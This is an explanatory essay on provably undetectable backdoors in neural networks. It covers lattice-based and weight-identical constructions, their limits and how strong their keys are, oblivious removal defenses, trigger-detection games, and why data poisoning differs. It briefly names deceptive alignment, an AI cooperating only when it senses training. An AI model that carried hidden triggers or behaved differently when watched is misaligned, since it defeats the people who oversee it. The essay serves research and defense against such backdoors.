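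A distance of 0.1 still allows a test whose detection rate is ten percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test achieves about as large a gap, or advantage, as the bound allows. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which are slightly too low on average in backdoored models. Their guarantee is stronger than the 2022 one in that it covers tests with unlimited computing time, but it allows a larger advantage than cryptographers would normally accept.

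#### What the key can and can't do

The key makes the model treat different inputs alike, but it does not let its owner choose a label. It could not make the model label a horse "airplane", as the red square does. For ordinary 8-bit images, adding z changes each pixel by one level out of 255, which no person would notice, so a model that treats the two pictures alike is correct. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore added a scaled-up version of z in their demonstration.

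The demonstration used a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, because reducing a picture to ten class scores merges many different inputs, which a bi-Lipschitz function can't do. A visibly altered picture of a boot came out closer to the original than a picture of another boot did. But the network's first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs. The bounds for these numbers, with the same factors left out, are a distance of 0.57 and a strength below 0.02. The demonstration therefore shows how the backdoor works, but not that the guarantee applies to a network of this size.

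In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted list brought the outputs more than 100 million times closer to zero than the best lists that three algorithms found. Bogdanov and colleagues had planted a list so good that the honest and backdoored layers were no longer statistically close. They think it plausible that no feasible test could tell the two kinds of layer apart, but they have not proved it.

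Other work comes closer to the models people use, but its guarantees are weaker or its models are less natural. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction for language models in which even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also describe two 2026 constructions for image classifiers, whose undetectability either holds against detectors with limited computing power or rests on experiments.

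#### A key worth less than no key

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 lattice-based construction has a strength below 1. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

The 2022 paper seems to claim the opposite when it compares changes of size d^ε with changes of size √d. But the √d figure comes from general theorems showing that random inputs in d dimensions are likely to lie within about that distance of the boundary between two classes. These theorems don't rule out adversarial examples much closer than √d. Bogdanov and colleagues say the 2022 paper did not analyse what an outsider could achieve in its models.

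For this construction, the fourth of the 2022 paper's reasons therefore fails, and the second is much weaker because outsiders can do better without the secret. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds. The signature construction also keeps its advantage when the original model is robust, because an outsider can't find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

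### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The bank can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor it can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, although a network that never changes would look suspicious.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, then use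 it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer, even if the program gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

The same approach can work for a model that predicts a number, if the true values are close to a linear function of the input for nearly all inputs. Let x* be the input the attacker has chosen. The defender picks two random points on a line through x*, so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input. If the model predicts 10 at a distance of 20 from x* and 12 at a distance of 30 in the same direction, the line through these values gives 6 at x*. A backdoor that makes the model output 500 at x* has no effect, because the defender never runs the model on x*. The attacker can't corrupt the predictions for many ordinary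 inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, which the defender can check. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

Randomized smoothing doesn't offer this protection because it evaluates the model on inputs close to x*, and a malicious trainer can corrupt all of those inputs with hardly any loss of accuracy. The 2022 paper's smoothing defense has a similar weakness, since it works only if there is a limit on how far the attacker can change an input.

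The method assumes nothing about the model except that it is accurate, but it makes strong assumptions about the task and its data. For linear functions, the inputs must be spread evenly over a known convex region, and small errors in the model can grow by a factor of about the number of input dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. They present their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems. No comparable result exists for photographs.

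They define success as producing nearly the same output whichever accurate model the attacker delivered. The procedure therefore removes natural weaknesses as well as planted ones, such as an honestly trained model's odd response to a rare input. It also removes correct exceptions. If the true values are linear except in a few unusual cases, the defender gets the linear answer for those cases too, similar to what happens with the okapis in partition voting.

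### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task than the bank's. Their defender sees one input at a time while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They set this up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class.
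2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of x* in the second step is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, there would be no way to tell the original function from the altered one, because either could be the other with one exception added.

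With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's best probability of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the defender is wrong about 0.1% of the time, up to that constant. If the attacker may change one input in 1,000, the formula promises little or nothing better than guessing.

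The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, repeatedly learns a function from a small sample of them, and takes a majority vote among the learned functions on the input in question, x*. Few samples contain an altered input. In a simple class, a function that agrees with the original function f almost everywhere but not on x* must be unusual, so the vote usually gives f's answer. In this setting, a planted trigger differs recognisably from the function's ordinary behaviour, but only relative to a class simple enough for exceptions to stand out.

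Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing time can protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. The defender can also protect some classes without learning them, such as decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of inputs go that deep. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a long chain of questions in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can reject inputs that take unusually many questions.

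No efficient defense exists for the class of all logical circuits of feasible size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, and note that a defender who had the secret used to build it could easily recognise the trigger. Information about how a model was made, like records of where its training data came from, can therefore help identify a backdoor when examining the finished model can't.

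Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. Nobody plants this behavior, so no attacker needs a method that works for a random trigger. They doubt that a defense based on learning would help, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the one for decision trees does.

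### Identical weights with and without a key

In the 2026 construction, an honest model and a backdoored model can have exactly the same weights. Both contain lists that make different inputs look alike, but only the backdoored model's trainer knows one. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal whether the trainer knows such a list, yet knowing one lets the trainer immediately make different inputs look alike, which nobody else could do in a feasible time.

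Here the model's history matters both to an investigator and to an engineer who wants a safe model, because a weakness that no one can find is harmless in practice until someone has the key. In the cats-in-hats example, the pattern's origin mattered to the investigator but not to the engineer. Someone who has a key does not necessarily have bad intent. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use one to prove who made a model.

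#### Why ordinary poisoning is different

These proofs don't show that an attacker who can only add or alter training examples can plant an undetectable backdoor. In the white-box constructions, the data are clean and the attacker controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, and cite the success of spectral signatures. This is weak evidence, because that method had mixed results in later tests.

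A better reason is that poisoned examples usually reveal the secret trigger. A model learns the red square from pictures that contain it, so anyone with the training set has 500 copies of the trigger. None of Sleeper Agent's training pictures shows the trigger, but the patch is visible as soon as the attacker uses it, and anyone can then copy it. No proof shows that a search of the poisoned model would fail to find the patch. Scanners caught many of TrojAI's planted triggers, which is consistent with the theory because the theory shows only that some backdoors escape every feasible test.

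Even without cryptography, poisoning can be undetectable when the trigger has a plausible innocent origin, as the hats do. But anyone can activate the backdoor by pasting a hat on a picture, so the attacker has no private control over the model.
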